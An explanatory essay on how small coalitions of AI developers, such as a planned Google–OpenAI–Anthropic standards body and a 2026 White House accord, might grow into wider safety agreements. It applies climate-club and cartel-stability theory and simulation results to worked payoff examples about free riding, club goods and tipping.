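# How small founding coalitions of AI developers could grow into broader safety agreements

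## What a founding coalition is and why outsiders may stay out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that train the most capable AI models, are planning a joint body to write safety standards for such models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. On 29 September, six companies (those three plus Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document on safety controls and audits. Most of the world's AI developers belong to neither group, including Microsoft, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and every developer in China. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades when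 outsiders like these join, though mostly in work on other problems, especially climate change.

### The basic terms

A founding coalition is the small group that first adopts a shared commitment and sets the terms on which others may join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will form one if the planned standards body goes ahead. An outsider is a developer or state that could join a coalition but has not. A company can help found one coalition while staying outside another. Google is helping to found the standards body, but it is not among the signatories of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a pledge that a group of governments and developers made in November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also listed Meta and the governments of the United States and China as absent.

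A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, members or not. Reducing the risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon is a public good, because it also protects people in countries that signed no agreement. A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to outsiders. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for a club good in AI. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits, so a developer that refused would lose those customers.

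Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. A developer free rides if it lets its rivals spend months on safety tests, benefits from the added safety, and ships its own model early.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers are each deciding whether to pay 10 units for thorough outside testing. Each developer's testing prevents 30 units of harm that would have fallen evenly on the ten. If all of them test, each pays 10, gains 30 and ends up 20 better off. But whatever the other nine do, a developer gains only 3 from its own testing, so it is better off staying out. If they all reason this way, nobody tests. A club good, which only members can have, makes joining worthwhile if it is worth more than 7 to each member.

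The example assumes that everyone agrees on the 30. In AI, the parties dispute how large the benefit of safety is, or whether it exists at all, which makes safety a contested public good. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that in September Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development, and that within days Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible". An outsider that puts the benefit of caution at zero does not believe it is free riding.

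### Clubs for members and clubs for everyone

The economist James Buchanan published his theory of clubs in 1965 to deal with goods that are neither fully private nor fully public. A guide to his work from Essential Scholars (2023) explains that many people can use a road, a park or a library at once, but only until it gets crowded. That gives existing members a reason to limit their numbers.

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, two political scientists who study voluntary environmental programmes, distinguish Buchanan clubs from what they call voluntary clubs. A Buchanan club exists only to produce something for its members, and free riding is not a problem because anyone who doesn't pay gets nothing. A voluntary club exists to produce a public good, such as cleaner air, and its members bear costs to benefit people who never joined. Outsiders breathe the cleaner air whether or not they join,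 so it gives them no reason to pay the fee.

Reputation may give outsiders a reason to join. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied about 3,700 American facilities and a widely used environmental standard, ISO 14001. They point out that a firm can clean up its plant on its own, but it gets the club's good reputation only if it joins. Since the public good doesn't motivate firms to join, the club has to offer them a private benefit.

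Buchanan clubs therefore stay small because members keep others out, while voluntary clubs stay small because outsiders see no reason to join. An AI safety coalition is a voluntary club by its stated purpose, but it can also resemble a Buchanan club because each member's influence over the standards shrinks as others join. A company with one vote in three has more say than a company with one vote in thirty. Founders may sincerely want everyone to follow the rules and still be slow to let others help write them.

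Keeping a benefit for members is also hard. Green (2015), in *The strength of weakness*, argues that the political usefulness of clubs depends on benefits they can withhold from outsiders, and notes that in some climate clubs it is hard to tell who is a member. The Paris Declaration has a version of this problem. Its signatories agreed to share early warnings of serious incidents, which could be a club good if the warnings stay among them. But they also agreed to put the non-sensitive results of their safety evaluations in a public repository, where outsiders can read them without signing. Publishing the results is probably right for safety, but it gives outsiders one less reason to sign.

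Companies may stay out of a coalition for reasons other than free riding. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and says each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta signed the White House accord, so it seems to object more to a common rule-setter than to making promises. Other companies may not have been invited yet. Li Jia reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that the planners of the standards body had not settled its membership rules and did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. These cases call for different remedies. A club good may bring in a free rider, but it does little for a company that is waiting for an invitation, and a company that doubts the danger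 might accept the benefit without changing its mind.

### Three meanings of growth

People may say a coalition has grown when more developers or states join, when existing members accept stricter commitments, or when a law or treaty turns the voluntary promise into an obligation, so that no one it covers can choose to stay out.

The White House accord has so far become slightly stricter but has not gained any members. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December that the same six companies had agreed to deadlines, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The accord may become law, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the White House as weighing whether to make it binding. California may also pass its own law, but so far it has only recommendations, which Governor Gavin Newsom released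 in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains that under these recommendations the state would write baseline standards for all AI companies and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

A coalition can grow while its commitments weaken. Suppose four developers promise not to release any new model until outside testers have cleared it. Eight more would like to join but don't want to give testers a veto. The four rewrite the promise so that each company will consult testers "where appropriate", and all eight sign. The coalition has tripled in size, but its promise no longer requires any member to delay a release.

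Real coalitions face the same pressure, though the evidence is looser than the invented case. Unger's *Climate club politics*, a 2026 review of 136 publications, reports that members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which now has 223 members, found common objectives harder to agree on as the group expanded. That shows slower agreement, which isn't quite the same as weaker rules. *Government Clubs*, by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, found that among voluntary environmental programmes run by governments, those with the most valuable regulatory benefits had the fewest members. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to politics: agencies cannot be seen to give large favours for little in return, so they attach demanding entry requirements to the best rewards. The study compares different programmes rather than following one as it grows. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a generous enough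 club good will attract many members by itself.

### The case for starting small

In *The Case for Climate Clubs*, David Victor argues for starting climate diplomacy in small groups, after two decades in which global talks had produced little. He divides countries into enthusiasts, which will bear costs before others do, and reluctant countries, which need a reason to join. Enthusiasts in a small group can work out deals that give reluctant countries that reason. The group should be small enough to handle a complicated bargain and large enough to make coordination worthwhile, and its founders should design it from the start to expand.

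Much of the appeal of a small group is that it avoids the consensus rule, which lets a few determined countries block everybody else. In *Making the Idea of Climate Clubs a Reality*, Victor complains that diplomats gave up the ability to work with the countries that matter most in order to seek agreement among all. Moisés Naím made an early case, in 2009, for picking the few countries that count, and Unger places him among the writers who judge a country's relevance by its emissions. Robert Falkner, a scholar of international relations, adds that small groups make bargaining easier, can offer incentives for membership, and give great powers a privileged position, which makes the arrangement more legitimate to them.

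If Li's account is right, something like a veto has already held up one plan to regulate AI. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. The British government has a similar idea for states. It wants to use its G20 presidency to set up a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

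The remaining argument is that a few like-minded members can accept rules that a large and mixed group would refuse. But most of the literature that Unger reviewed analyses hypothetical clubs, and she found no real climate club with binding rules and sanctions, the type that Falkner and colleagues consider the least politically feasible. She also cites research finding that most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance either burned no coal when they joined or were already well on the way to giving it up. The first to join may be those who have to change little to keep the promise. This may also be true of the AI standards body, whose main job, according to ETV Bharat, would be to set practical benchmarks for commitments that its three founders have already made in public.

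### The case against

Critics of clubs first question their legitimacy. Unger describes the worry that a small group will write rules and industrial standards for the whole world, and that poorer countries will have to accept them. In response to such concerns, Germany, which had initiated the G7's Climate Club, courted countries of the Global South to make it more representative, and the club grew to 46 members. Expanding a club helps with legitimacy but gives up some of the advantage of being small. For AI, the American senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards.

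A sharper complaint is that incumbents will write rules that suit themselves. Testing and audits cost money, and an expense that Google would hardly notice could keep a start-up out of the market. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who drafts them, who is allowed to take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has an obvious interest in saying so, since Cohere is a smaller competitor. But Cohere signed the Paris Declaration, so the company doesn't object to safety coalitions as such.

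The analogy with climate may mislead when it comes to rivals who stay outside the coalition. China, the United States and the European Union produce 43.5% of global emissions, by the figure Unger cites, and a deal among them would cover that share even if nobody else joined. AI risk may not fall in proportion to membership in the same way. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a coalition of all its competitors might remove much less of the risk than its market share suggests, and members who slow down could lose the lead to the developer that did not. But if the danger comes only from the few most capable models, a handful of companies could cover nearly all of it.

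Victor himself warns that pushing clubs too fast can undermine the global engagement that any lasting solution needs. He would use small groups of motivated pioneers for very disruptive changes and larger, expanding groups for mature technologies. He also suggests making clubs open agreements that others can join. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of giving outsiders a reason to join.

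Several kinds of evidence bear on how a founding coalition could grow. Formal theory can show which coalitions hold together if their members reason as the model assumes, but not whether real members reason that way. Computer simulations can add actors of realistic size and let them join one after another, though the results are only as good as the modeller's assumptions about costs and motives. In laboratory experiments, real people make choices for real money, but the sums are small and no one's company is at risk. Case histories of states and firms involve high stakes, but they can't show what would have happened without the coalition. Membership lists and compliance audits of AI coalitions are the most direct evidence, but these records are short and recent. Data on the AI sector show how much of the frontier a founding group could cover and who would remain outside it. Legal texts establish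 what competitors may agree to and what governments can compel, but not what either will do.

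## Formal theory of when a small coalition holds and grows

Economists developed the standard test of whether a coalition will hold by studying cartels. A cartel that raises a product's price benefits every firm selling it, including firms that never joined, so its members face much the same free-rider problem as a safety coalition. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues modeled an industry of identical firms in which some cut their output to raise the price and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. In their model, the outsiders always earn more than the members. George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, which other firms encourage but don't join.

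### The two stability conditions

Write M(k) for what each member earns when the coalition has k members, and O(k) for what each outsider earns. The coalition is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member gains by leaving: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1).
- No outsider gains by joining: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

Economists call these internal and external stability. The first condition uses k − 1 because a member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1 members. A member thinking of leaving should therefore compare its current payoff with what outsiders would get then, not with what they get now from the efforts of k members. In the cartel, a member's departure lowers the price, and that loss may be enough to keep the member in, even though every outsider is doing better than it is.

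D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. Their proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms one at a time as long as an outside firm would gain by joining. The last firm to join gained by doing so, and since all the firms are identical, no other member wants to leave. But a stable cartel can be tiny. In their worked example, a cartel of three is stable whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

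The main objection is that the test is narrow. It considers only one firm joining or leaving at a time, so it misses cases where several members leave together. It also assumes that a firm ignores whether others will follow it, and it allows only full membership or none.

### Eight developers

Suppose eight identical AI developers are each deciding whether to be cautious. Caution lowers a developer's own payoff by 10 and raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by 4. If k developers are cautious, each of them gets 4k − 10 and each of the others gets 4k. A developer that is cautious alone loses 6. The members of a coalition decide together whether to remain cautious.

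With three members, each member earns 2 and each outsider earns 12. If one member left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop and everyone would earn 0. A member would therefore drop from 2 to 0 by leaving, so all three stay. A fourth developer would earn 6 by joining but earns 12 by staying out, so it doesn't join. The group stays at three, even though each developer would earn 22 if all eight joined.

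The eight could sign a pact under which, if anyone leaves, everyone else stops being cautious, but this threat would not be credible. A developer that believed the threat would stay, because it would lose 22 by leaving. Once a developer had left, though, the other seven would each get 18 by staying cautious and nothing by stopping. They would stay cautious, and the developer that left would get 28. The same threat works in a group of three only because the two who remain are better off stopping.

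### Small or shallow

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to study what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. In one, countries decide whether to sign and how much to do. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can renegotiate at any time. In both, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share the resource.

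The example of eight developers uses a simpler version of the game, from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). In that version, the number of members in a stable coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of contributing divided by the benefit each player gets from one contribution. Here that ratio is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5, so the coalition has three members.

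The formula implies that coalitions are largest when there is least to gain from them. If one developer's caution is worth only 1.3 to each of the eight, the ratio rises to about 7.7 and all of them join, but each gains just 0.4, or 3.2 for the whole industry. If it's worth 4, full cooperation would bring the industry 176, but only three developers join. If it's worth 6, only two do.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a "small coalition paradox", in which coalitions tend to be either small or shallow. In Nordhaus's model, a larger group takes account of the harm that emissions do to more countries, so it asks more of each member, and the temptation to leave grows with every country that joins. Only groups of two or three hold. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) found that a coalition can nevertheless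 be large if its members cooperate only partially.

Developers who deal with each other for years can punish anyone who cheats, but Barrett shows that this doesn't help much if the punishers are free to change their minds. Suppose a developer has skipped its turn at caution and must make amends by being the only cautious one for a round. In a group of three, the other two get 4 each during that round and would get 2 each by forgiving the cheat at once, so they go through with the punishment. In a group of four, the other three would get 6 each by forgiving instead of 4, so they forgive. The cheat knows that they will, so the threat doesn't deter it, and the limit on the group's size is again three.

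These results depend on several assumptions. The players are identical and know the payoffs. Nobody can keep the benefits from outsiders, and each contribution adds as much as the one before. Each player decides alone whether to join, but members choose whatever is best for them as a group. In one version, Barrett assumes that members always keep their promises, and the coalition is no larger. On this account, tighter monitoring of the three developers would not bring in a fourth.

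Barrett applied the theory only to states and warned against applying it carelessly to companies. Firms can write contracts that courts will enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, but they may be unable to negotiate openly if it doesn't. A contract would stop the eight developers from cheating on one another, but it wouldn't make any of them sign it.

If the developers decide in turn, the first five stay out and free ride, and the last three join because they can see that nobody else will. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to lead by example. The main objection to Barrett's result is that some real actors do contribute early. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, points out that countries, cities and businesses have taken costly action on climate change without any guarantee that others would follow. Barrett would have to answer that their payoffs differ from those in his model,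 and he agrees that linking a public good to something else, such as trade, can support more cooperation.

### Adding a club good

Suppose that membership also brings a club good that is worth 2.5 for each fellow member and takes no resources to provide. Shared security research could be such a good if the members could keep it to themselves. A developer that joins three founders then gets 7.5 from the club good plus the 6 it would get from membership without it, or 13.5 in total. It would get 12 by staying out, so it joins. Its joining makes membership worth more to the fifth developer, which also joins, and so do the rest.

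The table shows what a newcomer earns, depending on how many developers are already cautious and assuming that they carry on.

| Already cautious | Stays out | Joins, no club good | Joins, club good of 1.4 | Joins, club good of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 | 15.6 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 21 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 18 | 26.4 | 33 |
| 7 | 28 | 22 | 31.8 | 39.5 |

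Caution costs a newcomer 10 and returns 4, so the newcomer needs at least 6 from the club good. If the club good is worth 2.5 per fellow member, two founders can offer only 5 and a third developer stays out. Three founders can offer 7.5, so the critical mass is three. If the cost and return of caution stay the same but the club good is worth only 1.4 per fellow member, four founders can offer 5.6 and five can offer 7, so the critical mass rises to five.

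Until a fourth developer joins, each of the three founders has an incentive to leave. A founder earns 7 by staying but would earn 8 by leaving, because the other two would now continue without it. Those two would earn 0.5 each with the club good, whereas they would each lose 2 without the club good. So the club good, which is meant to attract outsiders, also removes the threat of collapse that held the three founders together. If one leaves before a fourth developer joins, the group settles at two and stops growing.

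To start, the coalition therefore needs enthusiasts, who will accept earning 1 less than they could. A purely selfish founder might also stay if it were sure that the others would join, since each member of the full group earns 39.5, but it would have to be sure before the others had decided.

With the weaker club good, three developers can hold together out of self-interest, because if one left, the other two would lose money and stop cooperating. A fourth and fifth must then join at a loss before a sixth has a reason to join, so a coalition can be stable at three members and still have no way of reaching five.

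A penalty on outsiders can give countries a reason to join, as a club good does. Nordhaus would use tariffs on countries that stay out of his climate club, but members might not impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### Tipping

The chain reaction after the fourth developer joins is an example of tipping. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on how neighbourhoods become segregated. In his model, the more members of one group have left an area, the faster the others leave. The paper defines a tipping set as a group that can make everyone else switch by switching first. Any three of the eight developers form a tipping set if the club good is worth 2.5, and any five do if it is worth 1.4.

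They also give an example in which ten unequal players can each join or stay out. Player 1 gets 0.91 by staying out, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. Anyone who joins gets 1 for each other member. If player 10 joins first, player 1 follows, because 1 is more than 0.91. Player 2 can then get 2 by joining instead of 1.82 by staying out, and the chain continues through player 9. If player 5 joins first, players 1 to 4 follow and the chain stops there. Recruiting player 10 therefore brings in the most others, but player 10 also has the strongest reason to refuse, because it gets the most by staying out.

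Players can also leave in a chain. If player 10 leaves the full group, player 9 gets 8 inside and 8.19 outside, so it leaves too, and eventually everyone does. With these figures player 10 would leave, since it gets 9 as a member and 9.1 as an outsider. Heal and Kunreuther therefore make a small mistake in treating the full group as stable. Changing 0.91 to 0.89 would fix the example without affecting their point.

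They show that a climate treaty has a tipping set if three conditions hold. The cost of joining must fall as others join. The cost of staying out must not fall as the treaty grows. And once enough countries have joined, staying out must cost more than joining. They think these conditions are plausible because members can share the cost of developing new technology and lose less business to countries with laxer rules. One of their examples is the switch to unleaded petrol. The United States paid to find a new additive and adapt car engines, and after that other countries had little to do except modify their refineries.

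The main objection is that nobody can identify a tipping set in advance without knowing everyone's payoffs. The European Union adopted climate policies and tried to recruit other countries, but not all of them followed. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that the EU is not a tipping set but may be part of one. That may be true, but it is hard to disprove, because whenever a coalition fails to tip the others, its supporters can argue that it needed one more member.

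### Admitting the most willing first

If founders recruit the most reluctant player early, they may have to weaken the rules to get it to join. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) recommend that the states that want the most cooperation found the agreement and then admit others one after another, an approach they call sequential construction. They argue that it greatly eases the trade-off between a broad agreement and a deep one, and they assess this claim with data from the history of the European Union and from twenty environmental agreements.

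The order in which developers join could affect how strict the rule is. Suppose three of eight developers want twelve weeks of outside testing before each release and the other five want four. If all eight write the rule together and decide by majority, they will settle on four weeks. If the three write it first and require unanimity for any change, the others can join at twelve weeks or stay out, and those that join can't lower the requirement without the founders' consent.

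But unanimity also lets the newcomers block anything stricter. If the founders later decide that more powerful models need twenty weeks of testing, any of the five can refuse. This is the main objection to sequential construction. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, which decides by consensus, examines whether an organisation becomes less able to promote cooperation as it gains members. The danger seems greater for AI than for an agreement whose subject hardly changes, because founders can't write the right tests for models that don't yet exist. The founders could reserve the power to tighten the rules, but newcomers would then be agreeing to obligations they can't foresee.

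The order of admission also doesn't give the five developers a reason to accept twelve weeks. Founders still need a club good, a penalty or some way of making caution less burdensome.

### Early action that lowers later costs

Hale thinks that climate policy has often worked by making action cheaper. He writes an actor's gain from acting as

g = v[P(A)] − c(a) + b(a)

Here A is what everyone does, and P(A) is the collective result, which the actor values at v. The actor's own action, a, costs it c and brings it a private benefit b, such as cleaner air in its own cities. The usual model of a public good has no b and keeps v and c fixed. Hale lets all three differ between actors and change over time. As A grows, c falls while b and v rise. In what he calls catalytic cooperation, actors with low costs or strong convictions move first, and their actions make it easier for others to follow.

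Wind power is his best case. Between 1970 and 2000, California, Denmark and Germany together spent about $3.6 billion on wind research and subsidies, and the cost of wind power fell by 85 percent. China and Texas were later installing more of it than Europe or California, and they didn't need to care about the climate to do so. Under catalytic cooperation, early action changes people's preferences, whereas in Schelling's tipping their preferences stay the same and they change only their choices as they see what others do.

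Hale also argues that large numbers can make cooperation easier, contrary to the usual view. With more actors, it is more likely that a few will be keen enough to start. A chain reaction stops where there is a large gap between one actor's threshold for joining and the next one's, and there are likely to be fewer such gaps when there are more actors.

In the earlier example of eight developers, without any club good, suppose the three founders build testing tools that anyone can use, which lower the cost of caution for every later developer. If the cost falls from 10 to 5, a fourth developer would get 11 by being cautious and 12 by doing nothing, so no outsider joins. If it falls to 3, the fourth developer gets 13 and becomes cautious, and so do all the others. Outsiders join only if the cost falls below 4, the benefit a developer gets from its own caution, because caution is then worth the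 cost whatever the others do.

Tools that are free to everyone can't serve as a club good, and a developer that uses them may become more careful without joining the coalition.

The main objection to Hale is that costs may not fall far enough to end free riding. Critics of the Paris climate agreement, which Hale presents as the leading example of his approach, complain that it does little to change countries' incentives to free ride. Barrett insists that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Hale accepts that sanctions and exclusive benefits will be necessary if too few actors are willing to start, if costs fall too slowly, or if the gaps between actors are too wide. His examples also come from technologies that people wanted to buy for other reasons once they were cheap. Safety tests may differ, because a test can get cheaper to run and still delay a release by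 two months.

### What the models take as given

None of these models can establish how large the payoffs are. In the eight-developer example, the coalition needs three founders with a club good of 2.5 and five with a club good of 1.4. At 0.8, even seven members could not attract the eighth. A real coalition would have to estimate these values from evidence about its own industry, and it might discover its critical mass only by trying to grow.

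Theorists must also decide who the players are and how their actions combine. Barrett admits that real countries are certainly not identical, and the same goes for AI developers. The example also assumes that every cautious developer reduces the danger by the same amount. Suppose instead that any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, so that caution is worth 32 to each of the eight if all of them are cautious and nothing if even one is not. Starting small would then be much harder, because without a club good three founders would each lose 10 and get no benefit. But if all eight joined, the coalition would hold without any further incentive, since a developer that left would give up a net gain of 22 and get nothing.

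The players may not see the same game. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who wins and who loses rather than a collective action problem. In such a conflict, an outsider resists a policy because it expects to be worse off under it.

A developer that sees no value in caution would calculate its payoff differently from the other seven. It loses 10 by joining, before counting the club good. With three founders and a club good worth 2.5 per existing member, it would expect a net loss of 2.5 from joining and no loss from staying out. If the other outsiders value caution, they will join first, and the sceptic will follow once there are five members, because the club good is then worth 12.5 to it. If all five outsiders are sceptics, the three founders will recruit nobody. If the club good is worth only 1.4 per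 member, a sceptic will stay out even when the other seven have joined, because the club good would be worth only 9.8 to it.

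## Computer simulations of coalitions that start small

It doesn't matter which three of the eight developers in the earlier example found the coalition, because all eight are identical, but it could matter a great deal among real developers or states. A simulation can give each actor its own size, costs and expected losses, and then calculate which actors join and in what order.

In *The Club Approach*, Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues (2017) presented what they believed was the first agent-based model of climate clubs. An agent-based model is a program in which many actors each follow a simple rule and respond to what the others have done. Theirs has 141 actors, counting the European Union as one, and uses real figures for each actor's emissions, income and vulnerability to climate change.

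### How the club grows

Every club member must spend 1% of its GDP on cutting emissions. If all 141 actors did so, the world would avoid damage worth 3% of its income, three times the cost. A club covering half of the world's emissions produces half of that benefit, which outsiders also enjoy.

Members also get a club good, which is easier access to one another's markets. It grows with the logarithm of the other members' combined income:

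club good (% of GDP) = scale × ln(other members' share of world income, in %)

Nobody knows how large such a benefit would be, so Hovi and colleagues try several values of the scale. In a club of the United States and the EU, each would gain about 0.3% of GDP at a scale of 0.1, 0.6% at 0.2 and 0.75% at 0.25. They cite estimates of 0.2% to 0.5% for a real transatlantic trade deal, which makes 0.1 look about right, and they call 0.25 very optimistic. Even at 0.2, a country that joined a club of all the other countries would get a club good worth only about 0.9% of its GDP, slightly less than the fee.

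Each run starts with the enthusiasts, which join automatically. Each reluctant actor then joins if the club good plus the damage it would avoid by cutting its own emissions is more than 1% of its GDP. Each new member makes the club good larger, so the program repeats the comparison until no more actors join.

In some runs, members can then make conditional commitments, offering to cut their own emissions further if a particular outsider joins. In the example of the eight developers, an outsider loses 6 by joining three founders if there is no club good. If the founders promise two extra safety measures in return for its joining, each measure is worth 4 to every developer and costs 15, split equally among the founders. The outsider now gains 8 from the extra measures, which outweighs its loss of 6, so it joins. Each founder's share of the cost is 10, but it gains 8 from the measures and 4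 from the newcomer's caution, for a net gain of 2.

Once the newcomer has joined, though, each founder would save 10 and lose only 8 by dropping the extra measures. Hovi and colleagues assume that members always keep such promises.

Finally, each enthusiast checks whether it is better off than if the club had never existed. If not, it leaves, and everyone reconsiders. This test is much easier to pass than internal stability, because an enthusiast may stay even when it would do better by free riding.

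### Who has to be in at the start

The table shows the percentage of world emissions that the club ends up covering. In each cell, the first figure is without conditional commitments and the second is with them.

| Founders | No club good | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 76 | 0 / 100 |
| United States | 0 / 0 | 41 / 47 | 47 / 77 | 100 / 100 |
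| EU | 0 / 0 | 36 / 50 | 61 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
| United States, EU | 0 / 50 | 50 / 56 | 61 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
| United States, EU, China | 50 / 50 | 50 / 56 | 61 / 79 | 100 / 100 |
| Brazil, South Africa, India, China | 37 / 37 | 37 / 51 | 37 / 77 | 100 / 100 |
| Thirty most vulnerable countries | 0 / 30 | 30 / 44 | 30 / 80 | 30 / 100 |

Without a club good, conditional commitments achieve little. Hovi and colleagues tested ten groups of founders, and the commitments helped only two of them, each of which recruited only China. With a club good at a scale of 0.2, the same commitments bring coverage to between 76% and 80% whoever the founders are. The enthusiasts spend between 0.1% and 1.2% of GDP on these commitments, so they can cost more than the original fee.

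China is easy to recruit because it produces 27% of the emissions and so causes much of the damage it suffers. The thirty most vulnerable countries have only 1.5% of the world's income, and at a scale of 0.1 access to their markets would be worth about 0.04% of GDP to China. China still joins them, so the benefit it gets from cutting its own emissions must already cover at least 96% of the fee.

Those thirty countries have the most to fear from climate change, but without conditional commitments they recruit only China, even at the highest scale. China accounts for nearly all of the 30% in the table. With conditional commitments, they do as well at 0.2 as any other founding group, presumably because China can make large promises once it has joined. Treating thirty governments as a single bloc is also a generous assumption, as Hovi and colleagues admit. If AI works at all similarly, a group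 of small, worried developers should look first for a large one that is almost willing to be cautious by itself.

Membership grows in jumps. Without conditional commitments, the coalition of four founders led by China and India stays at 37% as the scale rises from 0 to 0.2, but the whole world joins at 0.25. So even if a coalition has recruited nobody for years, we can't tell from its membership whether it is close to recruiting everybody.

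### When the damage is in dispute

Hovi and colleagues reran the model with the damage 50% lower and found little cooperation unless the club good was large. When they made the damage 50% higher, participation rose in most cases and fell in none.

In Barrett's formula, by contrast, coalitions shrink as cooperation becomes more valuable. The results differ because Barrett's members leave whenever free riding benefits them more, while the simulation's enthusiasts stay and its reluctant actors join partly to avoid damage to themselves, which grows with the total.

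Barrett's pessimism applies to AI if the founders would leave the coalition as soon as free riding benefited them more. If they mainly want the coalition to exist, the simulation is the closer model, and outsiders' beliefs about the size of the danger matter a great deal.

In the simulation, everyone agrees on the damage. If China alone believed it was half as large, it would expect cutting its emissions to repay only about half of the fee, and at a scale of 0.1 even a club of every other country couldn't make up the rest. An actor that saw no damage, like the sceptical developer in the earlier example, would never join at a scale of 0.2. At 0.25, it would join only after countries with 55% of the world's income had joined.

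Conditional commitments also become less effective, because a promise of extra caution means little to someone who thinks caution is useless. Only the club good keeps its value when the public good is contested. Founders who expect sceptics should probably put their effort into the club good instead of promising to be even more careful themselves.

### What the simulation leaves out

The model assumes that actors have complete information about one another's costs and benefits, that promises are fully credible and nobody cheats, and that each country decides as if it were one person. It also assumes that polluting industries don't move to countries outside the club. Hovi and colleagues warn that together these assumptions make clubs look easier than they are, so readers should treat the results as clubs' prospects under fairly favourable conditions. The model also ignores side benefits such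 as cleaner air, which has the opposite effect.

They tested whether disputes over other issues would change the results. Adding military disputes hurt the deals among China, the United States and India when the club good was small, and kept Iran out even when the club good was large, but the general pattern held.

The choice of club good may matter more for AI. Market access becomes more valuable as members join, which drives the chain reaction. Hovi and colleagues point out that exclusive access to a new technology would probably become less valuable, because each new member dilutes the advantage over competitors. An AI coalition that offered its members a technical lead might attract its first members easily but few later ones. Shared warnings about attacks seem a better choice, because a larger membership can report more attacks.

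Founders could also pay newcomers to join. Håkon Sælen, one of the model's four creators, studied a version with such payments in *Side payments*. A payment goes only to the country that joins, whereas extra emission cuts benefit everyone.

### Penalties on outsiders

Nordhaus simulated his climate club with 15 countries and regions instead of 141 actors. Members must set a carbon price at or above an agreed target, and they put a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He tried four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, and eleven tariffs, from zero to 10%.

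No region joined without a tariff, whatever the target carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 per ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join, and with medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. Cutting emissions that far cost so much that most regions accepted the tariff instead, and the tariff did them little harm because few members were left to impose it.

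His example of the United States shows how much a tariff changes the incentive to join. In it, the other rich countries have already joined and the target is $25. Without a tariff, the United States would pay $11.9 billion a year to cut emissions if it joined and avoid $10.7 billion of damage, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If it stayed out, it would gain $7 billion. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. More of that change comes from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders than from avoiding the members' tariffs.

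In Nordhaus's model, club members profit from the tariffs they impose on outsiders, which removes the usual doubt about whether they would carry out the punishment. He also assumes that countries will amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Without that assumption, a small club that penalised a large outsider might come off worse. AI developers can't levy tariffs. Governments could restrict access to their markets, but they would lose the use of the products they kept out.

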